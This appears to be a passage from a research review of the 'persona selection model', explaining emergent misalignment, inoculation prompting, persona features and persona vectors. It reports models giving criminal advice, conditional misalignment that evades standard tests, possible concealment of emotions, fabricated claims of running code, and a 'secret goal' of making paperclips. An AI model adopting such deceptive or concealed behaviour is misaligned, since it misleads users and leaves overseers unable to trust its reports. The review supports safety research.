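By this calculation, the probability of the honest character would fall to almost zero after 6,000 examples, but fine-tuned models usually give harmful answers only some of the time. Marks and colleagues themselves think the evidence is too weak to treat fine-tuning as only this kind of updating.

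Even if the rule holds only loosely, feedback might reach replies that training never sampled. If many replies depend on one character, rewarding those the model does write can make the others common too. For the company with the flattering assistant, rewarding rude corrections might bring out a contemptuous character that is unpleasant even to users who made no mistake.

### How far bad advice spreads

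Insecure code is only one of many kinds of training data that can cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct answers, obviously wrong answers or subtly wrong ones. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the correct ones did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

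Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, many of which were cartoonish. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so it does not depend on undoing safety training.

In all these experiments, the model imitated text written by another model that had been instructed to be wrong, and that text might have conveyed the misaligned character. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried reinforcement learning, which supplies no text to imitate. They rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers in four areas, and broad misalignment appeared in many of these runs. A single number per answer gives the model very little information about what a misaligned character is like, so they suspect that the model already had some representation of one.

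The reinforcement learning runs also depended more on the starting model. A version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. This difference did not appear when GPT-4o imitated written answers. One would expect this if reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already produces. Several other groups have since found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, cite Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) among them and note that even rewards that seem harmless can cause it.

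The o3-mini models sometimes named the character in their written reasoning. The original model often referred to its role as ChatGPT. Models rewarded for wrong answers more often mentioned other identities, such as a "bad boy persona", AntiGPT, or DAN, a character that users invented to get ChatGPT to break its rules.

### Asking for the bad behavior

If training on insecure code harms a model because the code suggests a malicious author, giving an innocent reason for the code should prevent the harm. Two groups published this method in the same month, and both called it *inoculation prompting*. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting, rather than for actual bullying.

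Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code but placed an instruction before each example saying that the model was a malicious, evil assistant. When they tested the model without the instruction, emergent misalignment had almost disappeared. The model still wrote insecure code, so it had learned the narrow habit without the broader character. An instruction that described the code's subtle errors also worked, but neither a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the errors nor a meaningless string did.

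Another of their experiments tested the role of characters almost directly. They first trained a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when told that it was Bob and in capital letters when told that it was Alice. They then trained it on answers that were both Spanish and capitalized, each preceded by a statement that the model was Bob. That statement reduced how much Spanish the model picked up about as much as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. The name could have this effect only through what the model had learned about Bob. The corresponding test with Alice worked much less well, and the researchers could not explain why.

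*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to sycophancy. A small Gemma model was trained on problems about common divisors in which the user always proposed the right answer and the model praised it. The model then began to agree with wrong answers too. Instructing the model during training to behave as if the user's solution was correct reduced this sycophancy. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective, which a theory about characters doesn't obviously predict.

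Instructions that were better at bringing out a bad behavior before training were generally also better at preventing the model from learning it when they were used in training. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, none of the instructions made a base model cheat on programming tests, but using them in training still reduced how much the model learned to cheat.

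Tan and colleagues offer an explanation of inoculation that doesn't depend on characters. An instruction to respond in Spanish makes Spanish less surprising, so training does less to change how the model behaves without the instruction. For malice, this explanation and the one based on characters are nearly the same. But inoculation also works on writing in capital letters, which has little to do with character, so its success only modestly supports the persona selection model.

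The method also leaves the model capable of the unwanted behavior. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt about the security of the model's code could still bring out broad misalignment, even though that prompt never appeared in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the same problem when harmless examples are mixed into the data and when the model is trained on good behavior afterward. All three remedies can produce a model that passes standard tests but becomes as misaligned as an untreated one when some feature of the conversation triggers the behavior.

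*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) helps explain which prompts bring the behavior back. In two sizes of Qwen model, it returned most strongly after prompts that put the network into a state similar to its state during training. Similar wording was a worse predictor. These results are correlational, but they suggest that inoculation moves a behavior to a different context without removing it from the model.

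### Looking for characters inside the network

A language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers for each token. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks this activity into many *features*, of which only a few are active at once. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

Wang and colleagues used one to look for the cause of emergent misalignment:

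1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activity as it processed part of its pretraining data.
2. They compared GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning on 44 test questions and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They *steered* the model by adding each of these features to its activity, to see whether the original GPT-4o became misaligned, and subtracted the strongest ones from misaligned copies. They limited the strength so that no more than 10 percent of answers became incoherent.

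Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and also on prompts that try to get around a model's rules by assigning it a role. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it made misaligned copies behave better. The increase in its activity alone separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the comparison. Its activity rose noticeably even when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, though those models still gave no misaligned answers on the standard questions.

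Most of the other nine features had to do with sarcasm, satire or fiction. The toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors. So training on bad advice probably does not bring out a single villainous character, and some of these models may be closer to a person who gives terrible advice as a joke.

Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in four openly available models, which they fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They scored 30 answers to each of eight questions. The table compares the highest misalignment rate from any of the three datasets with the highest rate from adding a single feature to a model trained on good advice.

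| Model | Misaligned answers after harmful fine-tuning | Misaligned answers after adding one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27% | 16% |

The researchers used feature descriptions to choose about 30 promising features per model, and about a fifth of these caused misalignment. Features drawn at random from those that had changed most in fine-tuning almost never caused it.

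They then searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful features. Many of the top results described villains, domination and manipulation, often on fan pages about fictional characters or in political blogs. Models fine-tuned on these pages mostly became incoherent, even when the pages were rewritten as questions and answers. They also had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Models trained on these gave misaligned answers up to 10 percent of the time. Training on questions and answers inspired by random pages produced less misalignment.

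Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character formed in pretraining to the assistant's role. Stories about villains would then have little effect because the model already knows about villains, while examples of the assistant answering like a villain would give the model new information about the assistant. They could not rule out the simpler explanation that something about the phrasing of model-written text is responsible.

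Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions for particular traits without a sparse autoencoder. Their method needs only a plain-language description of a trait, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. It averages the network's activity separately for when the model shows the trait and when it does not, then subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a *persona vector*, which developers can use to monitor, strengthen or weaken the trait.

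Chen and colleagues made vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Marks and colleagues find it most telling that instructions, examples in a conversation and fine-tuning all shift a model along the same vectors. Instructing a model to act evil and training it on evil behavior therefore seem to have much the same effect inside the network. The evil vector could also be broken down into features for insults, conspiracy theories and psychological manipulation, which were active on pretraining text about those subjects.

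Different characters may even share the same mechanism for forming preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models choose between pairs of tasks and worked out how strongly each model preferred each task. They found a direction in the network's activity that predicted these preferences. In Gemma-3-27B, adding this direction to the activity for one task and subtracting it from the activity for the other moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 1 to 99 percent.

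The researchers derived this direction from the default assistant's choices, then told Gemma to play an evil character. The evil character's preferences were slightly negatively correlated with the assistant's (−0.15). If the direction represented only the assistant's preferences, its predictions should have had a similar negative correlation with the evil character's choices, but they had a weak positive one (0.24). Steering along the direction controlled the choices of all six characters tested, and it made the evil character more evil.

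These results come mainly from characters assigned by a prompt. When Gilg and colleagues compared the ordinary Qwen-3.5-122B with a copy fine-tuned to be a sadist, a direction found in one predicted almost nothing about the other. Steering did not work on that model either. Larger models may keep their characters more separate, or training may change a character more deeply than a prompt does.

### Objections to the evidence

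Nearly all the evidence for the persona selection model predates this version of the theory, which might also have fit the opposite results. For example, most insecure code probably comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones. If the careless character in the table wrote insecure code as often as the malicious one, it would stay three times as likely as the malicious one no matter how many examples the model saw. A model that became sloppy but stayed friendly would then have counted as support for the theory.

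One reply is that the training examples look deliberate, since the assistant adds security holes to simple code for no apparent reason. A finding that is harder to dismiss is that models trained to use archaic bird names began to answer as if they were living in the 19th century, and said that the United States had 38 states. It is hard to see what else the theory would have predicted. But Tan and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model associates such answers with ill will, but few people would have guessed that beforehand. To make real predictions, someone would have to estimate from pretraining data which traits go together before running the training.

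*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether emergent misalignment is as robust as it seems. In its experiments, a few good examples at first appeared to cure misaligned models almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. With the lengths matched, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. There was also little evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment. These results are a reason for caution about the quick recovery that Wang and colleagues reported, in which 35 small training steps on secure code reduced GPT-4o's misaligned answers to 0.1 percent.

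The usual measurements are also crude. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of bad behavior across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall scores often misbehaved in very different ways, and a single score can also count a loss of ability as misalignment. The differences in misbehavior fit the variety of features that Wang and colleagues found, but they make "the evil persona" a poor name for what training brings out.

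*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticizes earlier work for referring only vaguely to a malicious persona. It instead studies how similarly the base model represents different kinds of data, and examines whether the spread of bad behavior is surprising given those similarities. The two approaches may be compatible, since a character could be why a model represents bad medical advice and bank robbery as similar. But if similarity alone predicts how the effects of training spread, appealing to characters adds little to the explanation.

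### Is there anything behind the character?

Even if the Assistant is a character, something else in the network might also influence what it does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities:

- **The operating system.** The network only runs the simulation. Any goals in its output belong to the characters, much as the laws of physics have no plans for the people who obey them. Post-training may add simple extras, such as a filter for sexual content.
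- **The router.** Post-training creates a mechanism that chooses which character replies, and this choice can serve a goal that no character has.
- **The shoggoth.** The network is an agent with its own, possibly incomprehensible, goals and merely plays the Assistant. The name comes from a popular image of a tentacled monster holding up a friendly mask.

The router is the least familiar of these. Suppose a model can play one character who knows about events up to 2025 and another whose knowledge stops at 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a liar, or it could switch to the second character whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users even though neither character lies, so a search for dishonest characters would find nothing.

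If the operating system view is right, making a model safe comes down to giving its Assistant character good intentions. On the other two views, the model could still behave badly even if the Assistant had good intentions.

Researchers looked for evidence in what Claude writes outside its usual role. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a plain request for a poem about cats, without the markers that normally show a user is speaking, it continued the request as though it were part of a computer file. This looked much more like a base model predicting text than a hidden agent with steady goals, which would presumably have shown some sign of them.

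A coin-flip test gave a different impression. The researchers wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and assign one of two tasks based on the result. Heads meant a simple probability problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water, which it strongly dislikes. The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words rather than its own. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The preference for the task it likes held across 50 versions of the message, including some that swapped the sides of the coin. The base model usually gave each side about half the probability.

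This is evidence that post-training changed more than how the model predicts the Assistant's own lines, but it doesn't show what else changed. A shoggoth, meaning a single agent that plays all the characters, might share the Assistant's preferences. The model might instead have learned to tell stories that turn out the way the Assistant would like, or the other characters might have picked up some of the Assistant's traits. Gilg and colleagues looked for a set of preferences that all of a model's characters were pulled toward, as one might expect if a shoggoth were playing them. They found no clear sign of such preferences, although their method would probably miss a shoggoth that rarely interfered.

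Evidence from inside networks may also make the theory look better than it is. Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates. If so, researchers will mostly find the ones carried over. The search that found the toxic persona feature used a sparse autoencoder trained on pretraining text, so it was well suited to finding old features but not new ones. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method. Other studies have found features that exist only after post-training, including some related to refusing requests. One study put their share at under 1 percent, but nobody knows how much these features matter.

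The theory may also fit future models less well. A network can learn to pursue goals without any characters to draw on, as programs that taught themselves chess and Go have done, and as the hopping robot did when it learned its backflip. Marks and colleagues expect language models to keep reusing characters partly because the replies needed in post-training are mostly the kinds a helpful person could write, and reusing characters is an easy way to produce them. This reason would weaken if developers trained models for work unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data. Their other reason is that post-training has so far taught models relatively little that is new, but they expect it to teach more as it grows.

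On the other hand, each new model's pretraining data includes more text about earlier AI assistants, which gives the model a more detailed character to start from. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but the researchers did not notice the theory becoming less useful that year. They describe this as an intuition and have not measured it.

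## What does a model do when the wanted character is missing?

Developers sometimes want an assistant unlike anyone in the text a model learned from. Marks and colleagues mention traits that are rare in fiction, such as comfort with being turned off or having no lasting memory, and real uncertainty about one's own nature. If training mostly refines characters a model has already learned, a model without the wanted character will probably adapt a familiar one that earns the same rewards. Developers may not notice, because the two characters can behave identically on every training prompt.

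### Training that fits two characters equally well

Suppose the invented company rewards its assistant for politely correcting misspelled names, and the assistant soon does so every time. These rewards could have produced the honest, tactful character the company hopes for, or a people-pleaser who corrects only the mistakes that nobody minds admitting. Both characters write the same replies about spelling, so raters can't favor one over the other. The two would reply differently only when a user might mind being corrected, such as when he proudly describes a bad investment.

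The Bayesian account of training makes this precise. Take the odds of the target character against the substitute, meaning the probability of one divided by the probability of the other. Each training example changes them as follows:

> new odds = old odds × P(reply | target character) / P(reply | substitute character)

If both characters are equally likely to give the reply, even a million examples leave the odds between them unchanged. Which character the model learns then depends on its prior, meaning how probable each one was before training.

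Real training follows this rule only loosely. A reader commenting on the theory of Marks and colleagues suggested that it matters how common or simple a character is and how close it is to what the model already does. The outcome could then depend on where training starts. The reader proposed an experiment with two fictional assistants. John likes football, Renaissance art and the beach, while Sam likes basketball, Dutch Golden Age art and the beach. A model would read documents about both and then learn to say that it likes the beach, which fits either character. The experiment would measure how many more documents about John the model must read before it also reliably likes football. The reader reported no result.

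There is some evidence that the prior matters. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who varied how often a model's pretraining text described AI systems behaving badly or well. After post-training, the assistant was worse if the text had included more descriptions of bad behavior and better if it had included more of good behavior.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), models read documents about a charter of good conduct and then trained on perfect demonstrations of some of its clauses. They followed the remaining clauses inconsistently, and did worse when the documents only described models following those clauses, without showing any examples. This suggests that good behavior on the training prompts left much of the models' other behavior undetermined, though it doesn't prove that they had learned a particular wrong character.

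### An assistant trained to show no emotion

Marks and colleagues apply this reasoning to an assistant that is warm and personable but that developers train to say it has no emotions. Most people would suspect such a person of hiding their feelings, and the researchers predict that a language model will draw the same conclusion about the character it plays.

The table works this through with invented numbers. In each training example, the assistant denies having feelings.

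| Character | Chance of denying feelings | Before training | After one example | After two examples | After many examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows its emotions | 5% | 90% | 32% | 2% | 0% |
| Hides its emotions | 95% | 9% | 61% | 88% | 90% |
| Has no emotions | 95% | 1% | 7% | 10% | 10% |

Training removes the openly emotional character, so the developers would see an assistant that always gives the answer they wanted. But the character who hides emotions starts out nine times as likely as the one who has none, and that ratio stays the same throughout training.

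Small differences between the characters could help. If the character that hides its emotions sometimes slipped and denied them only 94 percent of the time, each example would favor the emotionless character by about 1 percent. After about 208 examples, the two would be equally likely. However, a liar who never slips would still fit the data as well as the emotionless character.

The difference might matter on prompts that have nothing to do with emotion. A character who conceals feelings may also conceal mistakes or doubts. Marks and colleagues similarly worry that if an assistant must respond eagerly to abusive users, the model might portray the assistant as frustrated and lying about it. They hope such dishonesty would extend only to white lies. They also consider a standard reply that it is unclear whether AI systems have emotions, but they cannot predict its effects because it is so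 unlike anything a familiar character would say.

All of this is a prediction rather than an experimental finding, though one part has indirect support. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They averaged the network's activations for each emotion to find a matching direction, then added these directions while the model chose between pairs of activities. Adding the "blissful" direction to an activity raised its rating by 212 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to turn an even choice into one the model makes about 77 percent of the time. Adding the "hostile" direction lowered the rating by 303 points.

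The model has internal representations of emotion that affect its behavior, and teaching it to deny emotions would not necessarily remove them. Marks and colleagues also describe a feature for "holding back one's true thoughts". It became active when Claude Opus 4.5 failed to reveal information it had, and on stories about people concealing their feelings. This suggests that a model can readily adopt concealment as a trait.

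The emotion representations that Sofroniew and colleagues found mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the current passage. By themselves, they aren't a lasting record of how the assistant feels, and the researchers stress that the representations don't imply any subjective experience. A model could use them to write about emotions and still play a character who sincerely claims to have none.

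Developers can sometimes avoid the ambiguity by rewarding a reply that the substitute would be less likely to give. Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep its *system prompt*, the instructions that come before a conversation, confidential. The assistant could say that it has no system prompt, or that it cannot disclose the prompt. Both replies keep the prompt confidential, but the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues recommend the second. The choice is harder when users ask about emotions, because either character could flatly deny having them.

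### Asking a model to play someone unusual

Prompting is a quicker way to see what a model does when a character is unfamiliar. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, asked seven models to write statements from the point of view of a person with a given background and opinion. Some of the assigned opinions were less common in the person's group, according to American survey data, such as support for more military spending among political liberals. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion or its opposite.

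The table shows the average percentage that supported the assigned opinion.

| Subject | Opinion alone | With a group more likely to hold it | With a group less likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

On average, the models were 9.7 percentage points less likely to express the assigned opinion when it was unusual for the assigned group, though they still got most of the unusual combinations right. They could usually express the same opinion when the prompt named no group, so they struggled to combine it with an unexpected background, not to express it at all. When they failed, they often wrote the stereotypical opinion instead, which is a substitute in the sense used here.

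Scarce data may be part of the reason. In real life, 44.5 percent of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. This mix of views may be less common in writing, where people often describe political groups by their typical views.

Preference tuning is a less likely cause. Liu and colleagues tested two sizes of a model called Tulu 2, each with and without DPO. The gap on political opinions was 26 points without DPO and 24 with it in the smaller size, and 11 without and 9 with it in the larger. All the models had some training as assistants, though, so earlier tuning could still have contributed.

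The models tuned with RLHF followed personas 90 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for those trained only on demonstrations. But the RLHF models' statements for a given persona varied up to 58 percent less in meaning. The RLHF models had also learned from different data, so the tuning method may not explain the whole difference.

A poor portrayal doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks knowledge of the character. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) tested how well models predict the survey answers of groups such as Democrats. The models either stated the percentages directly or produced 30 individual answers. The error was larger with individual answers, by 21 percent for GPT-4 and 44 percent for Anthropic's Opus. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because 30 answers cannot match most percentages exactly.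 But in another test, the prompt gave a coin's exact bias, and the models still gave heads the wrong probability when they had to predict the flip.

### Do newer models do better?

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar problems with more detailed characters in *The Chameleon's Limit*. They gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes, had every persona fill in a 44-question personality test, and compared the results with those of 2,058 Americans. Their coverage measure, the share of human participants whose answers were close to those of at least one simulated person, ranged from 6 to 80 percent, and adding more personas barely raised it.

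When the simulated people introduced themselves, they mentioned their gender 89 percent of the time and their country 86 percent, but their age only 30 percent and their social class only 23 percent. A simulated population like this would look mixed in gender and nationality but reveal little about social class.

The models that followed their instructions most closely also exaggerated the most. In Qwen3-32B, personas with a high level of a trait differed from those with a low level by 13.7 standard deviations. Xiao and colleagues note that psychologists usually consider a difference of 2 huge. That benchmark is somewhat unfair here because it comes from comparing groups such as men and women, who aren't chosen for being high or low in the trait. If a normally distributed population were split into thirds by the trait, the top and bottom thirds would differ by about 4. Even by that standard,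 Qwen3-32B's personas were caricatures. The prompts may have encouraged this by describing each trait only as low, neutral or high.

Extra training on literary characters made one model's personas less varied. Coverage fell from 47 to 16 percent, and 84 percent of the model's answers to the personality test were the neutral midpoint. Yet the same model gave the widest range of answers to moral dilemmas, so it had not lost all ability to vary its answers. Every model in the study had already been through post-training, so the study cannot show how much of the problem began in pretraining. It also leaves out the leading commercial models.

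*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) did test commercial models, and its target character was an ordinary one. The study compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. Players chose which of six potions to attempt and tried to discover the recipe, then took a surprise test on all six. People usually explored several potions, but GPT-5 often kept making one it had already mastered, so it did well during the game and much worse on the test.

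Telling GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as the human participants, who were university students, had little effect. Gemini changed in some ways but overshot, repeating potions less often than people did and cycling through them more. Students appear often in pretraining data, but few texts record how a student plays such a game move by move. The prompt may also have been too weak, because it described the conditions of the study but not how people behave in it. More data alone may not be enough, since Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments, also failed to match people overall.

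Results like these can depend heavily on wording. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured how much the model's answers shifted. They tested 57 attributes in seven pairs of small models, each pair being the same model before and after further training. Training changed the attributes' effects in a pattern that was partly predictable on new questions. But one model's pattern was little help in predicting another's, and after a change in wording, measuring the pattern again worked better than reusing the old one. A single figure such as 9.7 points may therefore be a poor guide to other models and prompts.

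In three models, Zhou and colleagues could separate the effects of preference tuning with DPO from those of the earlier training on demonstrations. DPO mostly strengthened or weakened existing persona effects together, while demonstrations changed their relative sizes. To compare the stages, they tried to describe each one with a single multiplier for all the persona effects. This left 22 to 31 percent of the error that came from assuming no change for DPO, and 63 to 97 percent for demonstrations. Smaller changes are easier to describe this way, but the contrast was still large in one model where both stages changed the effects by similar amounts.

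A model can respond more strongly to personas without being more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues compared models with human surveys, the more responsive version sometimes matched less well. Adjusting the confidence of the answers removed most of this disadvantage, but the models still made mistakes about which groups were more likely to agree.

### Pushing a model away from the assistant

Researchers can also change a model's character by altering its internal activity, which doesn't depend on finding the right words. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the characters that three models could play:

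1. They told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and bard, and asked it 240 questions in each role.
2. They averaged the network's activity over the answers for each role.
3. They subtracted the average of the role-playing answers from the average for the model's ordinary answers.

The resulting direction, the *Assistant Axis*, closely resembled the direction along which the roles differed most. Consultants, reviewers and analysts lay near the assistant's end, and ghosts, bards and tricksters near the other.

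Steering a model away from the assistant character made it more likely to adopt another identity. When Qwen 3 32B was given the role of a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. With some steering, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. With stronger steering, it called itself C-17 and talked about praying to the god of the code.

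At the extreme, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B also slipped into mystical or theatrical prose. One explanation is that pretraining taught the models this voice and steering brought it out, but the method may also have contributed. The axis points away from the average of the roles, which included many fantastical ones. Strong steering also pushes a network into states it rarely reaches, which can damage its writing. Qwen often invented a human life story, with a birthplace and years of work, so not every model falls back on the mystical voice.

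The axis also exists in base models. Lu and colleagues took the direction from the finished versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to". When steered toward the assistant, the models described helpful professions, such as therapist and consultant, more often and religious callings less often. When the opening was "I would describe myself as", the models more often chose words like friendly and kind.

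This suggests that the assistant developed largely from helpful human characters and that post-training added the idea of being an AI. The researchers also found almost the same main differences between roles in Gemma's base model as in the finished one. That is weaker evidence, because they measured the base model as it read the finished model's answers, so the similarity may partly come from the text.

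Models can move along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, all three stayed close to the assistant when helping with code or editing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about AI consciousness. The user's latest message predicted well where the next reply would fall. The drift may therefore partly reflect the subject and tone of the conversation rather than a lasting change of character.

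Distance from the assistant correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52), but distance alone doesn't identify the character that has replaced it. An angel and a demon were about equally far away, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. In two of the models, keeping activity along the axis within its normal range cut harmful replies to role-playing prompts by nearly 60 percent, with no loss on tests of ability. This means the axis affects behavior.

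### Human and fictional habits

Ordinary assistants also show traces of borrowed characters. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies", according to Marks and colleagues. Its only reason to include itself among the descendants of early humans was that it had learned from text by people who did. But explanations of evolution often use such phrases, and a model could repeat them without representing its own character as human.

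Other examples are harder to dismiss as figures of speech. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and described making mistakes while copying numbers from the screen. These claims could come from a model playing a human employee or programmer, or from models' general tendency to invent plausible details on many subjects.

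Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and it tended to reason worse when it did. Marks and colleagues think developers are unlikely to have rewarded the panic, since it didn't help with the task. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter summary of the theory, goes further and describes human-like behavior as the default. It says the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it.

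*LLMs roleplay characters*, a forum post, points out that the first proper chatbot had no training data about its own character. Its developers wanted it to be cheerful, helpful and never embarrassing to the company, and the base model had to infer what sort of person behaves like that. According to the post, such a person always talks like a customer service representative.

Some borrowed traits come from fiction. The clearest case is the paperclip goal that Claude Opus 4 produced, but the researchers had started its reasoning with a line about a secret goal, so any sensible continuation had to name one, and paperclips are the best-known choice. The model then gave the user an ordinary, helpful answer. The episode is good evidence that the model knows the stereotype of a dangerous AI and can apply it to the assistant, but poor evidence that the assistant normally has such a goal. It is more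 telling that, according to the researchers, assistants early in post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make paperclips.

Assistants also make mistakes that no familiar character would make. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the equation was correct, answered that it was not, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to limited ability. They argue that the model was playing a knowledgeable assistant who also tends to answer "no" to simple arithmetic questions, and that it failed to reconcile the two traits. They may be right, but the theory is hard to test with either strange or human-like behavior if it can explain both.

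## How can one tell that the wanted behavior is missing?

Before a full round of tuning, developers can check for a missing behavior by collecting many replies and counting how many show it. If none do, other tests can suggest whether the model lacks a skill, fails to combine skills it has, or has the behavior but rarely shows it by default. Finding the behavior is usually more conclusive than not finding it. If the wanted behavior is a polite correction, for example, a single one proves that the assistant can write one, but finding none may only mean that the sample was too small, the prompts were wrong or the grader missed it.

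The table lists the main tests. Two of them, the brief training and the audit, require a small trial of tuning.

| Test | What a positive result shows | Evidence that the test works |
|---|---|---|
| Count successes among many replies | Feedback has something to reinforce | Good for mathematics and toy tasks |
| Test each part alone, then have the model finish partly completed solutions | Where the model gets stuck | Mixed for the parts, none yet for the partly completed solutions |
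| Train briefly on demonstrations | The model already had something that fits them | Good for supervised training on checkable tasks |
| Grade many replies against a written standard | The same as counting, for behavior no program can check | Mostly inference |
| Try instructions, examples and steering | The model has the behavior under some conditions | Good for abilities that researchers hid on purpose |
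| Use prompts on which the target and a substitute differ | Which of the two the model is showing | Inference, with some indirect support |
| Audit the model after a trial run | Whether gains spread beyond the training prompts | Experiments at one company |

### Counting successes in a sample

Suppose a developer collects n replies to a prompt and finds that c of them succeed. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

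> pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k replies out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to pick k that all fail, where c is the number of successes. With 64 replies, 2 successes and k = 8, the fraction of picks in which every reply fails is (56 × 55) / (64 × 63), or 0.764, so pass@8 is 0.236.

Estimating pass@8 by treating 2/64 as the true success rate gives results that are too low on average, especially when the sample is small. Here that method gives 1 − (1 − 2/64)^8, or 0.224. If one of eight replies succeeds, it gives 0.66, while the unbiased formula gives 1 because those eight attempts did include a success.

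When no reply succeeds, the formula gives zero whether the developer collected 10 replies or 10,000, so a confidence bound is more informative. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the upper bound on the success rate at 95 percent confidence. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that seeing no cases does not show that a drug is harmless.

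| Failures without a success | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

Sixty-four failures are therefore weak evidence that a behavior is missing. A training run that draws 64 replies to each of 2,000 prompts collects 128,000 replies, and a success rate of 4.6 percent would yield nearly 6,000 successes to reward. To learn whether training will find anything, a developer needs a test about as large as the training run. Even if that test finds no successes, the run could still produce about three. No practical test could distinguish the invented assistant's one polite correction in a billion from none at all, but any practical training run would also be too small to find that correction.

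The bound also holds only if the test resembles training. A developer should use the same kinds of prompts and the same sampling settings as in training, since settings that make replies more varied can produce behavior that other settings never would. The medical paper raises the question of how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects. The same question applies to graders, because the bound doubles if they overlook half of the successes.

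### What predicts the result of reinforcement learning?

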